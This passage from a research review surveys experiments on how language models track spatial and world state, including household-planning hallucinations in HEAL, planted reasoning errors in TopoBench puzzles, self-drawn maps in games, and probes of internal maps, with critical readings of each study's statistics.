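Every model tested made errors more often as journeys went on. From the first fifth of a route to the last, errors typically rose by about 20 points without the running conversation and 26 points with it. In levels with several connected zones, errors during the journey rose steeply, by 6.5 points with each fifth of the route. In the other levels they hardly rose, or even fell. In *Theory of Space*, GPT-5.2's score in text similarly fell from 78% in homes with two rooms to 66% in homes with four.

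Some questions cannot be answered from the evidence, and the correct response is to state that. GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 0.1% of such questions in the grid games. But it was wrong on 23% of the similar questions that Liu and colleagues asked about long logs of real command-line work, most likely because gaps in such a log are much harder to spot than a sealed room on a grid.

### Objects that the home does not contain

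Household planning offers a more direct count of inventions. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, gave 12 models a chore in words and a list of the objects in a simulated home, with the current state of each object and the states it can take. The model had to write out the goal as a set of object states, such as a washing machine that is on, and relations, such as soap inside the machine. The definition of an error is strict:

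```
hallucination = 1   if the output names an object that is not in the scene
                    or a state that is not among the allowed states
              = 0   otherwise
```

The researchers then created mismatches between the chore and the scene in four ways, for a total of 2,574 test items. The table shows what percentage of the objects each model named were not in the scene. The results are for VirtualHome, the harder of the two simulators. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

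| Change | Example | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chore fits the scene | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Extra object in the chore | "Be sure not to bump into the printer", with no printer | 12.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Needed object removed | Pack the books, with no books | 22.8 | 7.6 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| Objects renamed | Scene lists a pail, chore mentions a bucket | 8.0 | 22.6 | 31.0 | 3.0 |
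| Unrelated scene | Do the laundry, with only a table, cupboard and plate | 37.6 | 36.8 | 14.4 | 6.0 |

GPT-4o's rate in the unrelated scenes was 37 times its rate on the original items. Invalid states were much rarer. They made up 1% to 2% of the states GPT-4o named in every condition, but none of the changes was designed to cause them.

These rates mix several kinds of error. A model that writes "bucket" when the scene lists a pail has mislabelled an object, not invented one. Such mislabelling probably accounts for most of Claude's high rate in that row. In the other rows, the chore names the missing object and the prompt asks for a goal, so a model that writes "washing machine: on" may be restating the request without claiming that the machine exists.

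The written reasoning of two small models shows that some models assume the missing object is present. One, a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, then wrote that "perhaps the washing machine is part of the scene" and planned to use it. Reasoning may make this more likely. In the unrelated scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 36% with reasoning on and 18% with it off, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 6%.

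Specific feedback helped more than general feedback. In the unrelated scenes, Llama-3-8B at first named 66% of the missing objects that the researchers checked for. The rate fell to 59% when they told it only that its answer didn't fit the scene, and to 25% when they listed the objects that were not there. A record check could produce such a list automatically by comparing the objects in the plan with those in the scene.

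A plan can avoid invented objects and still be wrong. If the chore is impossible, the model should refuse or leave the plan empty. When the scene was unrelated to the chore, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or left the plan empty in 74% of its answers that contained no invented objects, compared with 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. In other cases, a model used whatever objects were present. For example, when asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model turned on the shower.

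Chakraborty and colleagues also tested three small models on chores with an extra object, giving them the scene as a picture, as text, or as both. The models named 32% to 47% of the absent objects with the picture alone, 30% to 41% with the text alone, and 24% to 36% with both. The gap between pictures and text is much smaller here than in *Theory of Space*, probably because the model only has to detect whether a printer is there, not work out where it is or which way it faces.

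## Planting errors in the reasoning to see what they do

Repeated probing can show when a map goes wrong, but not whether the mistake causes a wrong answer. An experimenter can test this by planting a mistake in the reasoning and comparing the model's success with and without it. Maniparambil and colleagues did so in *TopoBench*, published in March 2026. They also counted how often each kind of mistake occurs naturally, and found that the most common mistakes were not always the most harmful.

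### The puzzles

*TopoBench* has 900 puzzles in six families, each with 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard puzzles. In Flow Free, the model joins matching letters with paths that fill the grid. In Loopy it draws one closed loop, in Galaxies it divides the grid into symmetrical regions, and in Pattern it fills squares according to the numbers beside each row and column. In Undead, it places monsters in the empty squares of a grid that also contains mirrors, so that the right number are visible from each point on the edge. Ghosts are visible only in mirrors, vampires only directly, and zombies both ways.

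In Bridges, each number is an island. The model links islands with horizontal or vertical bridges until every island has as many bridges as its number. At most two bridges can join the same pair of islands, bridges can't cross, and all the islands must end up connected. The prompt includes this example:

```
puzzle          solution
3 . . 1 .       3 - - 1 .
. . 4 . 3       " . 4 = 3
. . . . .       " . " . |
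. . . . .       " . " . |
4 . 4 . 1       4 = 4 . 1
```

The signs - and | are single bridges, and = and " are double bridges. For example, the 3 in the top left corner has one bridge to the 1 in its row and two down to the 4 below it. The researchers' summary of the rules also forbids loops of bridges, but their prompt does not. The puzzle generator comes from Simon Tatham's Portable Puzzle Collection, whose *Bridges* game allows loops by default.

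The models had to solve the puzzles in text, without running code. GPT-5-mini did best, solving 71% of the easy ones and 24% of the hard ones. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 58% and 10%. Both models date from 2025. The researchers used DeepSeek to study errors because it was the strongest model that shows its full reasoning.

### Labelling the failed attempts

The researchers collected 750 of DeepSeek's reasoning traces, 50 for each difficulty level of every family except Loopy, where even the best models solved almost no puzzles beyond the easy level. GPT-5-mini judged each trace using the prompt, the puzzle, the correct solution and DeepSeek's final output. It chose up to three labels from a list of eleven and copied a short excerpt for each so that a person could find the passage.

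DeepSeek got the wrong answer in 455 of the traces. These are the main labels the judge gave them:

| Label | Meaning | Share of failed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit surrender | Gives up or asks for a solver | 76% |
| Repeated reasoning | Tries the same moves again from the same position | 33% |
| Representation drift | Changes how it reads symbols, coordinates or rules | 33% |
| Premature commitment | Builds on a wrong choice for three or more steps | 32% |
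| State-tracking failure | States a board that its own moves would not produce | 18% |
| Incomplete output | Gives no complete answer | 12% |
| Constraint forgetting | Makes a move that breaks a rule | 4% |

Two of these labels, representation drift and state-tracking failure, directly concern the model's picture of the board. State-tracking failure was the leading label on Bridges, where it appeared in 47% of the 45 failed traces and about 3% of the successful ones. On Undead, the judge found representation drift in 43% of the failed traces and state-tracking failure in 30%.

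Drift does not always prevent a solution. On easy Pattern puzzles, the judge found drift in 60% of all traces, yet DeepSeek solved 82% of these puzzles. If the two figures come from the same runs, at least 42% of the traces contained drift and still reached a correct answer. Pattern requires switching between rows and columns, which may explain why DeepSeek so often changed how it referred to the squares.

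### How far to trust the labels

Maniparambil and colleagues do not report how often the judge agreed with human readers. Some of the percentages are probably too low, because the judge could label only up to three main behaviours in each trace instead of listing every error. Surrender took one of those three places in most failed traces. The judge also had the correct solution, which it needed to recognise a premature commitment, but knowing that an attempt had failed could also have made it more likely to find faults.

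*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-5.6 Sol and two people marked 17 kinds of error, including repetition and premature commitment, in 42 agent runs. The model agreed with the people on 88% of decisions, and the people agreed with each other on 87%. However, most errors are absent from most runs, so two readers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was 0.54 between the model and the people and 0.47 between the two people. The model was therefore about as reliable as a person, but the people agreed only moderately on what counts as an error.

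Agreement also depends on the label. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two model judges agreed 80% of the time on whether a run contained "wrong reasoning", but kappa was only 0.17. *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels behaviours linked to biased answers, dropped two labels because kappa between the judge and people stayed below 0.3. Kappa for the remaining labels ranged from 0.30 to 0.84.

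Model judges do better when they only have to extract what a trace contains. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), a judge recovered 97% of the board coordinates that people had marked. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) has a model list the pieces and moves mentioned in a chess trace and a chess engine check whether they are correct. The engine can wrongly reject a move that the trace mentions as a future possibility, but the researchers found few such cases. This approach would suit state-tracking failure well, since a puzzle engine could run a replay check on the extracted moves and board.

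A test can also avoid using a judge by asking the model for the final board. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a starting grid of about 250 cells, the rules, and a list of events such as moving objects or reflecting part of the grid, then compared each model's final grid with a simulator's. GPT-5.6 Sol got 95% of the grids exactly right after one event and 13% after 64. Most of its wrong grids after 16 events had five or fewer wrong cells, but few did after 64. Newer models therefore still lose track of a board over long sequences, even when they don't have to choose the moves.

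### Planting the errors

Labels can show which errors accompany failure but not which ones cause it, so Maniparambil and colleagues planted errors in partial solutions to Bridges and Undead puzzles and had DeepSeek continue from there. They ran a solver and kept roughly the first 15% of its solution, with a log of the moves and a grid for each step. They then altered this partial solution, or left it unchanged for comparison, and checked DeepSeek's final answer.

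Suppose the partial solution to the example puzzle has two moves, a single bridge along the top and a double bridge down the left side. The main alterations could look like this:

```
correct start    corrupted grid   rule violation   wrong branch
3 - - 1 .        3 - . 1 .        3 - - 1 .        3 . . 1 .
" . 4 . 3        " . 4 . 3        " . 4 . 3        . . 4 . 3
" . . . .        " . . . .        " . . . "        . . . . .
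" . . . .        " . . . .        " . . . "        . . . . .
4 . 4 . 1        4 . 4 . 1        4 . 4 . 1        4 . 4 - 1
```

To imitate a state-tracking failure, the researchers changed one bridge cell in each of the last three grids and left the move log intact. Here, the top bridge has a gap, although the log records a complete bridge.

To imitate constraint forgetting, they added one rule violation at the last step without marking it as an error. In the example, the log and the grid both include a double bridge down the right side, but the island at the bottom needs only one bridge.

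To imitate premature commitment, they replaced the whole partial solution with a branch that was wrong from the first move, and cut it off before it broke any obvious rule. The bridge along the bottom of the example is legal, but it uses up the 1 in the corner. The 3 above that island can now connect only to the 4 on its left. At most two bridges can join them, so the puzzle can't be solved until the model removes the bottom bridge.

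To imitate repeated reasoning, they inserted two rounds of following a wrong path and backtracking. They also tested adding text of the same length that either repeated moves from the correct partial solution or contained random material.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles DeepSeek solved at each level and the overall change in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

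| Planted material | Bridges: easy | Medium | Hard | Change | Undead: easy | Medium | Hard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 82 | 32 | | 81 | 44 | 9 | |
| Corrupted grids | 88.9 | 73 | 19 | −7.8 | 63 | 35 | 1 | −11.7* |
| Rule violation | 87.3 | 66 | 20 | −10.6* | 67 | 28 | 5 | −11.3* |
| Wrong branch | 93.9 | 43 | 8 | −20.8* | 74 | 26 | 0 | −11.3* |
| Repeated wrong path | 94.7 | 76 | 24 | −4.0 | 70 | 45 | 2 | −5.7 |
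| Repeated correct moves | 91.7 | 85 | 32 | +1.1 | 82 | 45 | 6 | −0.3 |
| Random control | 93.5 | 80 | 30 | −0.5 | 71 | 33 | 3 | −9.0* |

Each condition was meant to have 100 puzzles per difficulty level, but the Bridges totals imply that only about 70 to 80 of the easy puzzles were counted. Weighting the three levels equally would change the main drops by only about half a point.

The effect of corrupted grids on Bridges is borderline, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 15.7 points to a gain of 0.3. Repeating a wrong path had no significant effect on either puzzle, and Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that repetition is a symptom of searching rather than a cause of failure. Their conclusion is more convincing for Bridges than for Undead, where even the random control produced a drop of nine points.

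A wrong branch did no harm on easy Bridges puzzles, but it nearly halved DeepSeek's success rate on medium puzzles and cut it from 32% to 8% on hard ones. Difficulty may also explain why other experiments found models more resilient. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) planted false facts, faulty steps and irrelevant text in the reasoning of nine open models on maths, science and logic problems. The models usually recovered, though less reliably when the error came early. But the test used only problems that all nine had already solved, and most of the alterations affected a single step rather than the whole partial solution.

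A correct answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the planted error, because it may have ignored the altered text and started again from the question. One test in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by hiding the question, so the model has only the corrupted reasoning to work from.

### Maps that contradict the log and maps that break the rules

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the difference between corrupted grids and rule violations to what the model needs to detect each one. In the example, checking the record exposes the gap in the top bridge, and DeepSeek can use the move log to repair the grid.

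The illegal double bridge appears in both the log and the grid, so comparing the two would not expose it. DeepSeek would have to count the bridges at the island marked 1, which allows only one. The researchers write that it instead treats the illegal position as correct and builds on it.

The results support this explanation only weakly, although it makes sense. On Bridges, DeepSeek solved 58.4% of puzzles after corrupted grids and 55.6% after a rule violation, a difference well within the margin of error. On Undead, the corrupted grids did slightly more harm. The researchers suggest that Undead requires a model to track more information, which may make the model more sensitive to conflicts between the grid and the log. Both kinds of error can hurt performance, but the experiment doesn't show that illegal maps are harder to recover from than contradictory ones.

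The planted errors also don't separate the two cases cleanly. A gap in a long bridge is visible in the grid alone, so DeepSeek might detect it without reading the log. Some rule violations changed a clue instead of adding an illegal move, so DeepSeek could detect them by rereading the original puzzle. In Undead, for example, two of the three types changed the stated number of monsters or the number visible from an edge. A cleaner test would plant the same illegal bridge in two versions, one with a matching log entry and one without.

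A separate experiment gives some further evidence that DeepSeek checks rules poorly, even when asked to check them. The researchers told it to count the bridges at each island after finishing and fix any mistakes. It solved 12 of 50 hard puzzles with this instruction and 20 without it. Part of that gap may be chance, but none of the nine altered prompts they tried clearly helped.

A model can also apply rules that don't exist. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, assumed constraints that were missing from a game's formal description and used them to work out later positions. They also tended to propose diagonal moves in a game that allowed movement in only four directions. A model that checks its map against such invented rules could make the map worse.

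### Common errors and harmful errors

How often an error appears is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The judge found rule violations in 4% of failed traces, and slightly more often in successful ones, but planting a single violation lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Repeated reasoning appeared in 33% of failed traces but did little measurable harm when planted. Premature commitment was both common and harmful.

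If rule violations occur in only 4% of failed attempts, eliminating them would fix at most 4% of those attempts, however harmful each violation is. The true share may be higher because each trace could receive at most three labels. The researchers did not plant representation drift, so its effect on accuracy remains unknown.

### Keeping the board outside the model

If state-tracking failures cause many wrong answers, giving the model a reliable board should help. Maniparambil and colleagues connected DeepSeek to an engine that applied the model's moves, rejected illegal ones and kept an accurate record of the board. The model could request the board as a text drawing or as structured data, including how many more bridges each island needed. It could also request a list of legal moves and the groups of islands already connected. The engine never suggested which move to make.

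These are the results on 50 hard Bridges puzzles:

| Available to DeepSeek | Puzzles solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No engine | 20 | 40% |
| Engine with drawn board only | 13 | 26% |
| Engine with structured state | 23 | 46% |
| Engine with structured state and drawn board | 21 | 42% |
| Engine with all structured queries | 25 | 50% |

Structured state raised the number of solved puzzles by three, and adding the drawing to it lowered the number by two. With the full set of queries, the number was five higher than with no engine. The researchers report a margin of error of ±13 percentage points for the 40% result, so all of these differences could be due to chance. A difference of two puzzles is too small to support their conclusion that the drawing is "at best redundant and at worst harmful."

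With only the drawn board, DeepSeek requested an accurate drawing 12.5 times per puzzle on average, yet solved seven fewer puzzles than without the engine. In the TEXT2SPACE experiments, a correct drawing helped because the model usually needed to compare only two objects. In Bridges, the model has to follow lines in four directions from each island and add up single and double bridges. The drawing may not have caused the lower score, though, because the engine also made DeepSeek work over many turns, which encouraged repeated trial and backtracking.

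With structured state, every final board was valid, compared with half of the boards without the engine. But DeepSeek still failed to solve at least half the puzzles. The judge had found state-tracking failures in 18 of the 50 hard Bridges traces (36%). If each of these failures had caused a wrong answer, a reliable board could have let DeepSeek solve up to 18 more puzzles, but it solved only three to five more. This suggests that many of the state-tracking failures were not the main reason for the wrong answer. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek could still lose track of the board in its reasoning between requests.

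Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's main difficulty is extracting constraints from a drawing, not reasoning with them. Without the engine, it typically converted the drawing into a list of islands, possible connections and equations, then worked from this list without redrawing the board. The structured queries returned a reliable version of the same information, but they also calculated legal moves and connected groups, which is part of the reasoning. The results therefore do not fully separate reading the board from reasoning about it.

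### Writing the puzzle as numbers

Changing only how the puzzle is written gives stronger evidence that reading the board is difficult. In a drawn grid, one token can combine parts of neighbouring cells, so two rows with the same number of cells may have different numbers of tokens. This makes it harder to tell which cells are above one another. The researchers rewrote the same puzzles as whole numbers separated by commas, which keeps the tokens aligned with the cells.

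The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with the original drawing and then with numbers, averaged over the three difficulty levels:

| Model | Flow Free | Bridges | Loopy | Galaxies | Undead | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29 → 34 | 74 → 91 | 9 → 16 | 1 → 29 | 44 → 18 | 53 → 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 → 38 | 69 → 81 | 11 → 23 | 19 → 35 | 73 → 65 | 75 → 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 → 51 | 58 → 95 | 6 → 13 | 5 → 37 | 29 → 23 | 66 → 69 |

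On hard Bridges puzzles, the number format raised DeepSeek's score from 40% to 74%, a gain of 17 puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 22% to 86%. DeepSeek gained much less from the engine, which left the original puzzle as a drawing. No model solved any hard Galaxies puzzle in either format, so the gains on Galaxies came entirely from the easier levels.

The same format hurt all three models on Undead and two of them on Pattern. Maniparambil and colleagues think the effect depends on how each model splits text into tokens and which formats it met in training. In Undead, the original symbols may also help, because a slash looks like the mirror it represents, whereas the model has to remember what a number means. Adding a picture of the puzzle to the drawing didn't reliably help either. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on Pattern by about seven points and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 18.

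## Whether the written map affects the answer

When a wrong answer follows a wrong map, the map may have caused the error. But the model may also have a more accurate internal representation that it wrote down poorly, in which case correcting the map would change little. An experimenter can change the map to see whether the answer changes, and can also look for a more accurate map in the activations the model computes before it writes anything.

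DeepSeek V3.2 solved fewer puzzles after Maniparambil and colleagues planted a rule violation on the board, so a wrong written state can cause a wrong answer. But because the researchers altered the boards themselves, the experiment doesn't show how much a model's own drawing affects its answer.

### Adding a drawing to a description

In April 2026, Wong and colleagues published a comparison of several ways to present the same game to a model. In the map tests, the models always received a text description of the current state and a short summary of the past. In one condition they also received a picture, and in another they had to draw a map before choosing an action. The four open models, from about 2023 to 2025, played Tower of Hanoi, Messenger and five BabyAI tasks. The table shows each model's score without and with its own map, where 1 is complete success.

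| Task | LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | LLaVA-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.65 → 0.60 |
| Messenger | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.47 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.33 |
| BabyAI: go to an object | 0.52 → 0.12 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.96 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 1.00 |
| BabyAI: open a door | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.32 | 0.40 → 1.00 |
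| BabyAI: pick up an object | 0.12 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.68 | 0.10 → 1.00 |
| BabyAI: pick up, then go to | 0.08 → 0.00 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.70 |
| BabyAI: put one object next to another | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.10 |

Drawing raised the score in 17 of the 28 comparisons and lowered it in 7. A picture raised it in 11 and lowered it in 8. Each BabyAI score comes from 25 runs, or 10 for Qwen3-VL-32B, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Both Qwen models' gains at opening doors and picking up objects are too large to be due to chance.

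The Messenger scores are hard to interpret because every agent scored below 0.5, the score an agent would get if it neither gained nor lost points.

One pair of LLaVA-7B runs in Tower of Hanoi suggests how a map might help. Without a map, the model wrote in its explanation that it would move a disk from peg A to peg B, but it selected a move from B to A, and it scored zero. With a map, it made a series of valid moves and got two of the three disks onto the goal peg.

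Wong and colleagues conclude from the game logs that drawing helps only if the model can draw the relevant structure accurately. LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B, which drew three pegs as a table of nine numbers, never gained more than 0.04 from drawing. LLaVA-7B, which used # for both walls and an airplane in Messenger, did worse in that game with a map than without one. However, the researchers did not score the maps, so it is unclear how often an error on a map led to a wrong move.

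### A correct map that did not help

Wong and colleagues added a third condition to the pick-up task for three of the models, to separate the benefit of having a map from the benefit of drawing one. In this condition, a program drew a correct map from the true state, and the agent received that map instead of its own.

| Model | Text only | Own map | Supplied map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
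| LLaVA-7B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did far worse with a correct map than with its own. The researchers conclude that the gain comes from drawing the map, which makes the model work out step by step where things are, rather than from the information on the map.

This argument rests on one model in one task, because the other two models rarely succeeded in any condition. The spread of the scores suggests that each run counted as a single success or failure. In that case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded in 6 of 25 runs with text alone, 17 with its own map and 4 with the correct map. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 17 and 4, but it could explain the gap between 6 and 4, so the result doesn't show that correct maps do harm.

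The prompts also differ in more than the map. The ordinary prompt asks for an action and then a reason, while the drawing prompt asks for a map, notes on how the map changed and brief reasoning, all before the action. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have gained only from reasoning first, and a prompt that asked for reasoning without a map might have worked as well. Wu and colleagues did compare drawing with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4's gains were modest. Wong and colleagues print no separate prompt for the supplied map, so it is unclear whether the model reasoned before acting in that condition.

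They also offer another explanation, which is that a model may find an unfamiliar map hard to read but draws its own in symbols that suit it. Other results in their study support this. When they replaced the description in Messenger with a grid of symbols and a legend, the score fell for six of seven models and rose for none. In Tower of Hanoi, they tried a table that showed the state correctly and marked empty places with −1, but some models misread −1 as a disk.

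Some of the supplied formats were themselves confusing. In a printed Messenger example, the agent is at (5, 5) and a ball at (7, 5) is two steps south, so the first number must be the row, counted from the top. The example doesn't explain this, but it also gives the directions in words, so a careful reader could work it out. A model that read the pair as (x, y) would walk east to reach the ball.

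In Tower of Hanoi, two models scored higher with a correct summary in words than with the one they wrote themselves. DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.49 to 0.57, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.23 to 0.27. These gaps are small, with only five runs per condition, but they point in the opposite direction from the map result. LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B fell from 0.16 to zero, so it apparently couldn't use even a correct summary.

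The second TEXT2SPACE experiment provides the control missing here, because the models drew a layout in both conditions. All six did better when a correct layout replaced the one they had drawn. Drawing may help a model by making it work through a layout, but errors in the drawing can still lead to wrong answers.

### Better answers without the map

In *Theory of Space*, writing a map before answering slightly lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and colleagues infer an "externalization gap", meaning that a model's internal belief about the layout is richer or more accurate than the map it writes.

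The scores could be lower even if the model has no better map inside it. A model that answers directly can use the record of what it observed while exploring. Suppose the text reported a lamp as straight ahead and "near", which in this test means at most two squares away. If a question asks where the lamp is from the same spot, the model can copy the answer from the record. On the written map it has to give a number of squares, and if it writes three, "near" becomes "mid" and the map is less accurate than the record.

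A wrong map may also make the answer wrong. Both models did better when a correct map came before the question, so they use the map and would probably follow a wrong one too.

Writing a long JSON map may also distract the model, or the format may make the map worse. One comparison suggests that the format lowers accuracy only a little. One of the nine kinds of question asks for the coordinates of objects as a plain list. GPT-5.2 scored 77.9% on it in text and 43.4% in images, close to the 75.1% and 42.0% for positions on its JSON maps. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% and 63.5% with the list, and 75.5% and 62.5% on its maps. The two scores may not use exactly the same formula, but a large loss from the format would probably still be visible.

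Distraction is harder to rule out, because Zhang and colleagues don't report the size of the drop and didn't test how the model answers after writing irrelevant text of the same length. They could also remove the observations and leave the model only its own map to see how much of the record the map omits, though neither test would measure an internal belief.

Good answers are weak evidence of a good internal map, because a model can give correct directions without a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York, and it nearly always produced valid routes. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets that could not physically exist, and the model did much worse when they forced it to take detours. The model was small and trained only on routes,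 so the result doesn't carry over directly to chatbots.

### Maps inside the model

Researchers look for information inside a model with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict a fact, such as whether a square is blocked, from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but *World Properties without World Models* (2026) points out that the model may not use it. The same study reruns published analyses on static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words, to see how much of the evidence for internal maps and timelines comes from associations between words.

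The most accurate maps come from a November study, *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Three open models from 2024 and 2025 had to cross a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles, seeing only the four neighbouring squares at each step. A probe used the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, to label each square as free, blocked or not yet seen.

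For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe got 97.9% of the squares and 79.0% of the whole maps right. For GPT-OSS-20B, it got 96.3% of the squares and 72.2% of the whole maps right, and for Qwen2.5-7B it got 79.7% of the whole maps right. Guessing the most common label for each square gets about 61% of the squares right but never gets a whole map right.

These maps are far better than most maps that models write, but the models did not have to construct them. The prompt listed every free and blocked square discovered so far, and software updated the list. The probe therefore shows that the models took in a map from the prompt, not that they could build one from a series of observations.

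Even with this information, the agents often chose poor moves. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 13% of attempts and Qwen2.5-32B in 58%. Luo and colleagues trained another probe to predict how far from the goal each possible move would leave the agent. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, this probe identified the best move and the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move and the probe picked a worse one.

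A probe trained on correct distances may work out part of the comparison itself, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already compared the moves. The researchers therefore altered the model's activity during play. Shifting it along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. Changes learned from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was free or blocked worked better. On 100 test grids, these changes raised the success rate from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. The system also replaced moves into known obstacles with legal ones, which may explain part of the gain.

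The Qwen models acted without a separate reasoning phase, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at its lowest reasoning setting. That may be one reason they left so much information unused.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a much coarser map in GPT-OSS-20B, one of the same models. The prompt showed the model the whole grid, drawn in characters, with sides of 7 to 15 squares. Their best probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly, and 76% at most. On average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was poor at locating walls.

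The larger grids probably explain part of the difference, and the method may explain more. Luo and colleagues gave each square its own readout, whereas Arghal and colleagues trained one probe for all squares, with the square's coordinates as an input. In the linear version of that probe, the model's activity shifts the prediction by the same amount for every square, so the probe can't identify which squares are walls. Arghal and colleagues take its 39% score as a sign that the model stores the map non-linearly, but this probe would have scored badly however the model stored it.

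After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy at reading the internal map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's success at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. A written map and an internal one may therefore differ partly because researchers read them at different times.

A blurred internal map could explain many of the agent's mistakes. Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probe recovered, although the share was only 37% in the densest mazes. The evidence that the map caused these moves is weaker. When Arghal and colleagues edited the activity in a single layer, the agent's choices did not change. Editing all layers at once changed them only when the edits were made at the grid's tokens, which is close to changing the prompt, or just before the action.

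In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, March 2026), the models had to work out the layout themselves, and the signals were weaker still. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two models from 2024, which read chains of relations, series of turns or series of movements and chose an answer without writing any reasoning. The researchers scored their probes by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. In English, the best values were about 0.38 for the relation between two objects, 0.40 for the final position and zero for the direction faced after a series of turns.

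The signals were strongest in the middle layers and faded before the output. The internal features that mattered for one kind of task overlapped by only 12% to 18% with those for another, so there was little sign of a single map for all three kinds of task.

Some of these signals did affect answers. When An and colleagues replaced middle-layer activity with activity from a different position, the answers shifted towards that position. Removing the features linked to position lowered accuracy on the movement task by 14.5%. The 29% fall they report on the turning task is harder to accept, because Qwen2.5-7B got only 28% of those questions right in English before the removal, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. The probe had also found almost no information about direction to remove.

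The contrast between the two studies fits the pattern in TEXT2SPACE, where models handled a layout better when they were given it than when they had to build it. But neither study compares a model's internal map with the map it writes for the same scene. Without that comparison, the inference in *Theory of Space* that models have a richer internal belief remains a guess.

### When drawing helps

Much of the disagreement about whether drawing a map helps comes from how well the model can do without one. Wong and colleagues found that in an easy task, walking to the right object, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded 96% of the time without a map and 60% with one. In a hard task, opening the right door, it never succeeded without a map but did so 32% of the time with one.

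Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly from the text and would answer 60% correctly from its own map. If it relies on the map for one question in ten, its score falls by 2.5 points. A model that answers 40% correctly from the text would gain 2 points by using an equally accurate map just as often. GPT-4.1's small loss on TEXT2SPACE fits this pattern, since its answers from text alone were much more accurate than its drawings.

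A stronger model tends to draw better maps, which helps explain why Qwen3-VL-32B gained in six of seven tasks while LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B gained slightly in two. But a stronger model may also need the map less, especially if it already reasons at length before it answers. Writing out a map may have added little of use to the reasoning GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would have done anyway. Some agents otherwise had to name an action before giving a reason, so the drawing prompt gave them their only chance to think first.

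The task determines which errors on the map matter. In the tests with panoramas, for example, maps helped the models count objects but usually made them worse at judging directions. A map also adds little if the model can solve the problem by arithmetic, as GPT-4 did with landmarks on a ring.

Some failures have little to do with the layout. In the BabyAI task of putting one object next to another, no model scored above 0.10, whether it used text, a picture or its own map. In the harder tasks, agents tried to pick up objects from too far away, lost track of what they were holding and struggled to split the instruction into steps, which even an accurate map would not have provided.

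## Records of agents in games and mazes

In most of the experiments so far, the model started with information about what the objects were and what the rules allowed. An agent in an unfamiliar game has to work this out while it plays. Its notes can be wrong about what a shape on the screen is, what a button does and how to win, as well as where things are.

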